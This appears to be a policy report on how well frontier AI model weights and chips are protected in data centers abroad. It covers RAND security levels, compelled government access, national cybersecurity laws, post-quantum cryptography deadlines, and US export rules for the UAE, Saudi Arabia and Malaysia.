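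Governments can also warn companies about spies and test their defenses. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report, proposes that US intelligence agencies share information about threats to AI companies and give key staff clearances to receive it. The NSA and other agencies would also test important AI systems every three months with realistic attacks. Nevo adds that better staff screening may need exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on US nuclear power offer a precedent. A foreign host with capable agencies could provide similar services if the developer trusted them, but few developers would invite another country's intelligence service to test their security by attacking their systems.

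The host country therefore matters more at higher security levels. At SL1 and SL2, protection consists almost entirely of software, company policy and a guarded building, which a large cloud provider can offer in many places. SL3 adds programs against disloyal staff, so employment law and local records begin to matter. At SL4 and SL5 the opponent is a state, which a private company has few ways to resist without another state's help.

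### A secure site whose government wants the weights

SL4's technology may not protect model weights in a country whose government can lawfully order local engineers to open the data center. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret, but it warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect for organizations based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. The same reasoning should apply to a company's site in such a country, even if the company is headquartered elsewhere.

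Technical controls help at first. If headquarters holds the keys and must approve every operation, local engineers cannot hand over readable weights, even if they are willing or frightened. If the chips run only code that headquarters has signed, the engineers also cannot install software that copies the weights. The developer can then truthfully tell the court that its local staff are unable to comply. This gives the developer a strong reason to limit local staff's powers. Those limits also protect the staff, because there is less point in threatening someone who cannot help.

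The host government can then take the machines. The police would help its officials, so they would not have to evade the guards or hurry, and they could keep the hardware for as long as they liked. Commercial chips are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. The developer would probably notice that the data center had gone offline, and could stop sending it keys and updates. But weights already decrypted on the chips stay there unless the hardware erases them when someone tampers with it, and current chips may not do this reliably.

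A secret order might work better. The government could forbid the engineers to tell their employer and require them to let officials study the site while it runs normally. Several SL4 measures, such as access monitoring and log review, depend on someone at the company seeing a warning and being free to act on it. Monitoring from headquarters would help, but officials with months of access to the building could learn what the monitoring misses.

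Such a site might still deserve an SL4 rating against criminals and other countries' hackers, but not against its host government, so a rating is misleading unless it specifies the attacker. Stricter cybersecurity duties for the operator would not solve this, because the government could still compel access. Unless that power is credibly limited, the developer needs to keep the weights out of the country.

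Keeping the keys in the developer's home country changes which government can demand them. A US developer that controls every foreign copy of its weights from California is harder for a host government to coerce, but US authorities could order it to unlock any of them. Americans worried about theft by foreign states may be comfortable with that, while a host government or a foreign customer with sensitive data may see it as a weakness.

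### What levels developers have reached

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). That would be roughly enough to keep out crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. The rating comes from unnamed people and doesn't show differences between a company's sites, but it fits what other evidence suggests.

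The companies' published plans have been modest. Nevo examined two frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Google DeepMind, in version 2.0 of its framework, planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or the company's own employees. Nevo found no commitment to any concrete security measure or benchmark in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have revised their frameworks since.

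Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some commitments in these frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation, and that many left the company wide discretion. They scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. For the part that includes security against model theft, the median was 21%. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than it has promised.

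Nevo thinks that developers spend too little on security because others would bear most of the harm from a breach, and because a company that invests heavily on its own falls behind rivals that do not. Both reasons apply just as much to a developer that keeps all its weights in the United States.

US facilities also fall short against state attackers. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Even if US national security came to depend on such protection tomorrow, the country would need years to achieve it. A full-scale secure facility would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo doubts anyone will build one without US government support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers falls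 short of SL5, and will probably still do so when AI can automate AI research.

Weaker attackers may also be catching up. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give an attacker access to its weights. But RAND's levels depend on what each class of attacker can do, which experts estimated in 2024. If AI gives small groups some of the abilities that only states used to have, measures that once met SL3 may no longer stop a crime syndicate, and a company could fall below that level without changing its defenses.

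If a developer at about SL3 moved every copy of its model weights to its home country, host governments would lose their legal powers over the weights, and the developer would have fewer copies to guard. This would not stop a capable foreign intelligence service, which could attack the home sites instead. Host-country law would matter more if developers reached SL4 at home, because a foreign site with the same equipment could then be clearly easier to steal from.

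## What national cybersecurity laws require, and whether it changes practice

The weakest-country argument holds only if the strength of a country's law affects how well operators protect the data centers there. Testing this requires a definition of strong law and evidence on whether companies behave differently under it.

### Four parts of a strong regime

A legal regime that protects model weights well would have four parts:

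1. a duty on companies to protect their systems, buildings and data
2. an authority that inspects them
3. penalties that the authority actually imposes
4. limits on the state's own access, such as a judge's approval before officials can open a system.

Duties, inspections and penalties give companies reasons to keep intruders out. These measures do not restrain the government from intruding, and inspections may help it do so, because an inspector who checks a data center's defenses also learns how they work.

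China is the hardest country to rank. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to grade their systems by importance and protect them accordingly, under police supervision. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). In 2022, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking this law and two others on data. A 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis described China's data privacy rules as detailed and thorough.

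Chinese law also gives the state wide access. The National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical help. Under rules from 2021, companies must report newly discovered flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so the government may learn of a flaw before anyone repairs it. China also requires companies to store Chinese users' data on the mainland, and Convergence Analysis notes that this gives the government more direct access to it.

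A criminal gang might therefore struggle to break into a Chinese data center that state security officers could enter lawfully. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell their models in mainland China, so state access matters less for their weights than for those of closed Chinese models. State access can also create more copies of data for criminals to steal. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what appeared to be a Shanghai police database with records on a billion people, and reporters confirmed that some of the records were genuine.

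Democracies also compel access to data. India's Information Technology Act lets the government order anyone in charge of a computer to help decrypt information, and refusing can bring up to seven years in prison. In early 2025, according to press reports, the UK secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data in its cloud storage, and Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from the country. A British minister needs a judge's approval for such an order, an independent check that Chinese law lacks. Even so, a developer that wants to keep its weights out of every government's reach would have few countries to choose from.

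### The duties in force in December 2026

The table lists the main protective duties in eight jurisdictions, with separate rows for US federal and Californian law. It leaves out deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Jurisdiction | AI developers | Data centers and cloud providers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general duty; security rules for defense contractors | No general duty; security authorization needed to sell cloud services to federal agencies | Not named in these rules |
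| California | Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers security (since January 2026) | Reasonable security for personal information | Named |
| EU | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models (AI Act, since August 2025) | Risk-management measures under national laws that implement NIS2 | Mentioned only in the AI Act's explanatory preamble |
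| UK | No specific duty | Duties for cloud providers since 2018; no minimum for data centers | General duties only |
| China | Data security duties, and security assessments for some public AI services | Graded protection for all networks, stricter for critical infrastructure | General duties only |
| India | Reasonable security for sensitive personal data | The same, plus a duty to keep system logs for 180 days | General duties only |
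| Malaysia | Security for personal data | Risk assessments and audits for designated critical infrastructure (since August 2024) | General duties only |
| Saudi Arabia | Security for personal data | Mandatory controls for critical infrastructure and for cloud providers that serve it | General duties only |
| UAE | Security for personal data, under laws that differ between free zones | Mandatory controls for designated critical bodies | General duties only |

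California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the most explicit about weights. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, and then do what they describe. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law sets no minimum level of security and does not provide for inspections, so a developer can comply by following a modest plan.

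The EU's AI Act sets a vague minimum by requiring only "adequate" cybersecurity. The preamble suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, but a preamble only guides interpretation. Convergence Analysis criticized the act for giving developers little idea of how to defend against the attacks it lists or how much security is enough. A voluntary code of practice has since added some detail. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's cybersecurity requirement in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

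Both laws apply to the developer rather than the site. The EU's duty covers any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever its servers are, and the text of California's law does not limit it to servers in the state. California and EU law may therefore protect a copy in Malaysia or the Gulf more specifically than the host country's law does.

The host countries' laws mostly protect personal data and services that the public depends on, and a file of model weights is not obviously either. Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024, for example, has criminal penalties and compulsory audits, but only for organizations that the authorities have designated as critical infrastructure. If a data center's operator has not been designated, the act's main duties do not apply there, even if it holds model weights. Some protections are not yet in force. India passed a data protection act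 with large fines in 2023, but the rules published in November 2025 delayed its security duties until May 2027.

Even within the EU, a data center's regulator may not be in the country where the data center is located. Under NIS2, a cloud or data center company answers mainly to the member state where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, so the authority responsible for its site in Stockholm may be in Luxembourg or Dublin. If that authority is weak, strict Swedish officials cannot fully make up for it.

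### A strong country without a minimum

The UK has capable security agencies and a good reputation in cybersecurity, but its data centers have no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or for staying in service, according to the government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026. The government designated data centers critical national infrastructure in 2024, but the designation did not create duties.

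The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, enter a data center, interview its staff, order temporary security measures and fine the operator for each day a breach continued. Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, but the bill sets no fixed standard for them. The House of Lords was due to consider the latest amendments on December 7, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, the government will need further regulations to bring the data center rules into force.

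The bill would cover data centers whose computing equipment is rated to use at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the site serves only its owner. These thresholds make sense for preventing disruption but are less suited to protecting model weights, because a site too small for its failure to matter to the public could still hold a complete copy. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips uses about 120 kilowatts and has roughly 13 terabytes of chip memory, which is probably enough for a frontier model. A developer could run about 80 such racks at a private site before reaching 10 megawatts.

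Inspections cost money, and the UK may not provide enough. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen the bill's scope and give regulators the staff and funds to enforce it. The bill had by then been in development for more than five years.

In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services. The government then proposed a new clause. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets it as a power to inspect and test AI developers anywhere in the world if a British energy company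 or data center uses their models. Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulatory friction already delays some of them. But the clause's stated aim is to protect British services, and inspecting a model for that purpose would not necessarily improve the security of its weights.

### Why the ITU index does not measure protection

The best-known ranking of countries on cybersecurity is the *Global Cybersecurity Index* of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The 2024 edition scored 194 countries on five areas, worth 20 points each: laws, technical institutions such as emergency response teams, national strategies and agencies, training and public awareness, and cooperation with other countries and with companies. Governments fill in a questionnaire and supply evidence, which ITU staff check.

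Forty-six countries scored at least 95 out of 100, which put them in the top tier. They include the United States, the UK, India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Of the countries in the table above, only China is in the second tier. Anyone using the index to look for weak host countries would find the Gulf and Southeast Asian hosts rated among the strongest in the world.

But the index measures governments' commitments. Bangladesh and Pakistan are in the top tier while Canada, Israel and Switzerland are not, though the ITU doesn't claim that a data center in Karachi is safer than one in Zurich. The UK reached the top tier without any minimum requirements for data centers. A country gets credit for having a law or an agency, regardless of how often inspectors visit, how large the fines are, or how easily the government can compel access. The index therefore covers part of the first of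 the four tests and little of the other three. It is still useful for finding countries that lack even basic laws and institutions, but few of those countries host advanced AI chips.

### What happened when US industries had to improve security

For better evidence that law changes behavior, RAND looked at industries that have lived with security rules for years. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared US regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, the electric grid and several other fields, and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a successful regime has four elements:

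- leadership with enough legal authority, staff and expertise
- clear security requirements
- independent verification that companies comply
- enforcement, through penalties, loss of a license or contract, or bad publicity.

When a regime handled any of these elements badly, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. The elements correspond to the duty, inspections and penalties in the definition above. None of them concerns government access, because the study treats the government as a protector rather than a threat.

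Nuclear power comes closest to having all four. Plant operators need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can suspend or revoke it. They report on their performance and on events that could compromise security. The commission directs its inspectors to the sites with repeated or serious problems, and it publishes violations. A company that finds the rules for classified government work too burdensome can stop doing that work, but a nuclear operator cannot escape its rules by giving up one customer.

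The chemical industry's requirements were sensible but had weaker support. Facilities with large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to meet 18 security objectives, such as deterring theft and controlling access, but could choose their own methods. A university laboratory, for example, could lock one building instead of fencing a whole campus. But the Department of Homeland Security didn't revise its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some facilities found it outdated. A country's law can also go from strong to weak by expiring, as the legal authority for this program did in 2023, when the government lost the power to enforce it.

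In health care, the requirements were much stronger than the checks on compliance. The privacy and security rules cover more than a million organizations, and the government at first relied mostly on them to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, including a lack of basic safeguards for electronic records. Even then, the regulator lacked staff. It lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while reported breaches and complaints rose.

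Defense contractors did no better when trusted to certify themselves. Audits in 2019 found contractors that lacked multifactor login and handled known software flaws poorly, although their contracts required better. The Pentagon responded by requiring outside assessments for many contractors. Independent checks can also be poor. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

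These cases are good evidence that legal duties nobody verifies leave large gaps between law and practice, but weaker evidence that verified duties prevent theft. Mitch and colleagues studied only the United States and had too little public data on security performance to say which regimes protect best. An inspector can confirm that a company has installed multifactor login without knowing whether a foreign intelligence service has found another way in. One cybersecurity expert told the researchers that rigid rules can turn security into a box-checking exercise, though a security manager found such rules easier to understand and follow.

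Few studies connect security law to actual harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares consumers' reports of identity theft between 2002 and 2009, using the fact that US states passed disclosure laws at different times. It estimates that the laws reduced identity theft resulting from breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is real but small, and it may come partly from warned customers protecting themselves, which has no equivalent when model weights are stolen.

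*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied more than 2,000 US health organizations. Those that invested in security before suffering a breach had fewer security failures later, but the benefit was smaller when they invested under pressure from regulators. This suggests that spending required by law protects an organization less than the same spending made voluntarily. However, organizations that invest voluntarily may simply be better run, so the result doesn't show that regulation is useless.

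Frontier AI should be easier to inspect than health care in one respect, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches and judge that mandatory government standards would give the most security, at the highest cost to industry, and that self-regulation would give the least security. They add that strict rules could slow US developers while competitors in China might face none. Convergence Analysis doubts that government agencies have the expertise to evaluate a frontier developer's defenses. Finding enough qualified inspectors could be the harder problem for a small host country, which may have several foreign-owned data centers and few people who have ever secured one.

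### One internal standard everywhere

Developers have reasons to protect their weights whatever the law requires, since the weights are their most valuable property. The leading companies also have money and skilled security staff. Convergence Analysis therefore concluded in 2024 that mandatory rules were unlikely to change these companies' security much. If a company applies one internal standard at every site, the host country's law makes little difference to its security.

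This fits how large technology companies organize security, since a company with separate access rules for each country would have more to maintain and more chances to make mistakes. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different sources for their security policies, including NIST's catalog of controls, international standards and RAND's security levels. None of these sources depends on the law of the country where a server is located.

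Contracts can also carry a standard across borders. Banks, shops and payment processors in many countries follow the payment-card industry's security standard because card companies require it, rather than because national law does. A developer could similarly require a cloud provider to meet its security terms at every site, and pay outside experts to check. If it copied the strictest country's rules into those contracts, the strongest law rather than the weakest would set the level everywhere.

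But a uniform standard can still be too low. The reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3 suggest that commercial incentives have not produced protection against state attackers. Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to security. Home-country law could correct this. A US requirement that covered every copy of American developers' models, wherever it is held, would also improve security at foreign sites without any change in the host countries.

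A company with a uniform global policy still depends on local staff, police and courts, and small operators that rent out AI chips may have no global standard to apply. The claim that a host country's law changes protection is therefore weakest for software controls at the largest cloud companies, and stronger for physical security, staff and smaller operators.

A direct test of whether national law changes how companies protect model weights would compare independent inspections of one company's data centers in countries with different laws, then do the same for smaller companies. Companies rarely publish such results, partly because the results would help attackers, so the case that national law makes a difference rests mostly on evidence from other industries.

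### Deadlines for post-quantum cryptography

The replacement of vulnerable encryption offers a current example of companies moving faster than national rules. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems that should resist both. NIST published its first three standards for it in August 2024, and governments have set different target dates for adopting the new methods:

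| Jurisdiction | Set in | Target | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | 2035 | Federal agencies |
| Australia | 2024 | End of 2030 | Government systems |
| UK | 2025 | 2031 for top priorities, 2035 for the rest | Large organizations and critical infrastructure, as guidance |
| EU | 2025 | End of 2030 for high-risk uses, 2035 for as many others as feasible | Member states, as a recommendation |

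These dates differ by up to five years, and hardly any legally bind an AI developer or a private data center. On December 2, 2026, the US government urged organizations to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement gave no date for completing the work.

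Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained the reason for the government's announcement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said the public faced no immediate threat. Both companies still moved up the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner.

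That is more than three years ahead of the earliest general deadline in the table, and no law required it. This supports the view that a serious threat changes a developer's practice faster than legislation does. But both companies had planned to take several more years, and changed their plans after their own models found the problem. An operator without such models would have had no comparable warning.

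Host countries still matter because an encrypted connection needs the same method at both ends. If a developer switches to newer encryption in 2027 and a data center abroad does not, the two must either keep using the older encryption or stop communicating. Someone could record a transfer of weights today and decrypt it years later, although by then the model would probably be far behind the frontier. The developer can refuse to send weights to a site that has not switched, and the risk of losing an important customer would probably be enough to make a large cloud provider switch. A binding national deadline would make more difference to small operators whose customers do not ask about encryption.

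## AI data centers abroad: the Gulf and Southeast Asia

A country's weak law can endanger a model's weights only if a copy is there, and can weaken oversight of compute only if the country has chips. Most advanced AI chips are in the United States, and US companies run many of the rest. The Gulf and Southeast Asia are the most important places to check whether weights and compute move to countries with weak law, because both regions are building data centers quickly and have worried US officials.

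### How much compute is abroad

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Global AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so these shares mostly reflect recent deliveries.

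Electrical capacity is distributed similarly. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centers in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. Companies' published plans would raise the total to 48.5 GW by 2030, with 35.3 GW in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the UK. About 22% would then be outside the United States and China. The study relies on what companies disclose, so it probably undercounts China. It also ranks the UK third, so it cannot include all of the 5 GW campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

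By 2030 the ten largest national markets would have 93% of capacity, so most countries with weak cybersecurity law would have hardly any AI compute. But the remaining 7% is about 3.4 GW, enough to power more than 20,000 120-kilowatt racks, each of which can probably hold a frontier model.

US companies run much of the compute abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. US operators accounted for 27% of the AI projects but 56% of the money invested in them. Domestic operators accounted for 19% of the investment and Chinese operators for less than 1%, and the operator was unclear for another 25%. The review predates the largest Gulf deals. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025.

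US ownership does not put these sites wholly under US control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish countries where AI companies have their headquarters from countries where the work takes place, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control.

### Why companies build there

Electricity is the main reason companies look abroad for data center sites. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. It finds that US projects still move faster than projects in most other countries, but that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain them. Gulf states offer both energy and capital. Northern Europe attracts data centers with hydroelectric and wind power and a cool climate, according to *Concentrated siting of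 AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026).

Before the 2026 war with Iran, the UAE could also build data centers quickly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a model-based estimate that connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States.

Data-localization rules, which require certain data to stay in a country, are another reason to put model weights abroad. India's central bank, for example, has required companies since 2018 to store payment data only in India. A rule that covers only storage doesn't require a local copy of the weights, because the model can run elsewhere, but a rule against processing the data abroad does. Strict data laws can therefore bring weights into a country whose other protections are weak.

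There is little evidence that AI developers choose a country because its security law is lax, and doing so would not save them much. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 35,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data center cost $1.4 billion, far more than a company could save on guards and audits.

In a Gulf monarchy, the ruling family can provide developers with land, electricity and money with few objections from courts, legislators or residents. The same weak limits on its authority mean that little would stop it from demanding access to a data center. A developer that builds there for speed also accepts this risk.

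### Johor and the gap in export law

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the clearest case of customers choosing a place partly because of a legal gap, but the gap was in US export law. Since 2022, the United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced AI chips. In guidance issued in May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a license for such chips even outside China. These companies could still rent chips that someone else had lawfully imported, and many reportedly did so in Southeast Asia.

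*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia has approved 117 data centers that could eventually draw about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 were operating in November 2026, and many of the 117 are for ordinary cloud services rather than AI. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for the Chinese company Alibaba. In November 2026, the United States put Speedmatrix, its Singapore parent Megaspeed and five related companies on a trade blacklist. Malaysia then advised its data center operators not to host or serve them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

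China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale chip smuggling, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, though trade records alone can't prove it. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping US-origin AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had seized $12.2 million of servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

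On December 1, Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The minister had said in November that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of such chips, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports. Officials cannot check how well companies protect the models on these chips if they do not know which companies have them.

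Yet Johor is only weak evidence that frontier weights move to countries with lax laws. Any weights on chips rented by Chinese companies are probably those companies' own, and Alibaba has published many of its models anyway. Johor matters more as a place where someone could run a stolen model unnoticed. A US rule of November 2026 requires licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia but exempts companies with US headquarters (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule may leave more of Johor's capacity with large US providers, which keep better records and have more to lose.

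### The UAE's agreements with the United States

The UAE wants to train and run AI on a large scale. Its leading AI company, G42, has close ties to the state, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In 2024 the Biden administration supported a partnership between G42 and Microsoft, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. US officials worried about G42's links to China, including reported ties to the equipment maker Huawei. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that Emirati officials told CSIS they were "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep broader economic ties with both China and the United States.

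In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a campus there that would eventually use 5 GW. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus, and US companies would operate much of it. OpenAI and Oracle would run Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on the campus. The UAE promised to invest in US data centers and to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States. Press reports at the time described a preliminary plan to supply the UAE with up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

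The chips arrived slowly because US law still required a license for each sale. In October 2025 the Trump administration reportedly left G42 out of a deal to export Nvidia chips to a few companies. G42 responded that it had the protocols to house and own such chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department promised to monitor compliance but did not publish the requirements. Just Security estimates that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Together, the two data centers would equal only about 1.4% of the world's AI data center capacity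 in 2024.

G42 announced that it would govern the chips through its own "Regulated Technology Environment", which it described as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. That description does not make clear whether the department's conditions covered the protection of model weights or only where the chips went and who used them. The Middle East Institute in Washington urged the department to publish the conditions so that other countries would know what they had to meet.

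### The July 2026 rule

Eight months later, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations in the UAE. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10, 2026. It moved the UAE into a group of countries that includes long-standing US allies, but kept the license requirement for advanced chips unless the recipient and every end user are on the list. The list has three parts:

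- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Others can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

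G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. According to the rule's introduction, they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. A note to the list ends their approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The note's wording suggests that they would need this notice even if they became US companies. A law firm's summary, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives the deadline as April 10, but the published rule gives it as April 6 in both the introduction and the note.

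The rule does not define a US company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors would own most of G42. That would give the US government more power over the company, but its data centers in the UAE would still be subject to Emirati police and courts.

The Commerce Department justified the change mainly by the UAE's relationship with the United States. It cited the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its part in the US campaign against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. On security, it pointed to the UAE's system of export controls and to a US export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities to stop goods from being diverted. The rule does not mention model weights.

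A Just Security article argues that the United States gave up its oversight for very little, and it found no new Emirati security commitments in return. G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the conditions attached to its earlier shipments. The article says Chinese customers could find it easier to use data centers in the UAE remotely, because the limits on such access were in the export licenses. It also expects model weights to be harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority. It notes that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump and Witkoff families before the November approval.

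Core42 disagrees and argues that the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Neither side can show how much protection was lost, because the earlier conditions are still secret. The loss could be serious if they required independent inspections and limits on local staff, but the model weights may be about as safe as before if they mainly required G42 to count its servers and report its customers.

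Some US controls remain. Approval under the July rule does not override export restrictions based on how someone uses a chip. The November 2026 rule on remote access created such a restriction for data centers that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, so it probably restored some of the control that, according to Just Security, the United States had lost. The department can also remove a company from the list. The threat of losing future chips gives G42 a strong reason to follow US wishes, though removal after a theft would not recover the weights.

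The Commerce Department's reasons apply better to hardware than to model weights. An officer who visits a warehouse may notice missing servers but not a copied file. Emirati officials' close ties to G42 also make compelled access a greater concern than an ordinary break-in. Because the site's operator answers to the national security adviser, officials might not need a court order to get in.

### Sites with frontier weights and sites with only chips

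Developers decide where to send their models' weights, so permission to receive chips does not by itself put a frontier model on them. Whether the developer is on the UAE list also matters little. Anthropic, for example, is not on the list, but its models can run on chips owned by Amazon or Microsoft.

Public information is much better on chips than on weights. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, but its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the ones they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many customers connect remotely. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't serve frontier developers. A large chip order is therefore poor evidence that a site holds frontier weights.

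| Site | What is known about the chips | What is known about frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Advanced Nvidia chips in use | Microsoft says they provide access to OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| AWS in the UAE | Servers offline from March 2026 until at least July | Customers can call Fable 5.1 from the UAE Region, but it may run elsewhere |
| Stargate UAE | Under construction in July 2026 | Intended for OpenAI; no public list of models |
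| G42's own sites | A "first batch" of the approved chips had arrived by July 2026 | No closed frontier model publicly confirmed |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Some Blackwell chips since December 2025 | xAI has announced plans to offer its Grok models with Humain |
| Speedmatrix in Johor | Nvidia chips, reportedly run for Alibaba | Unknown |

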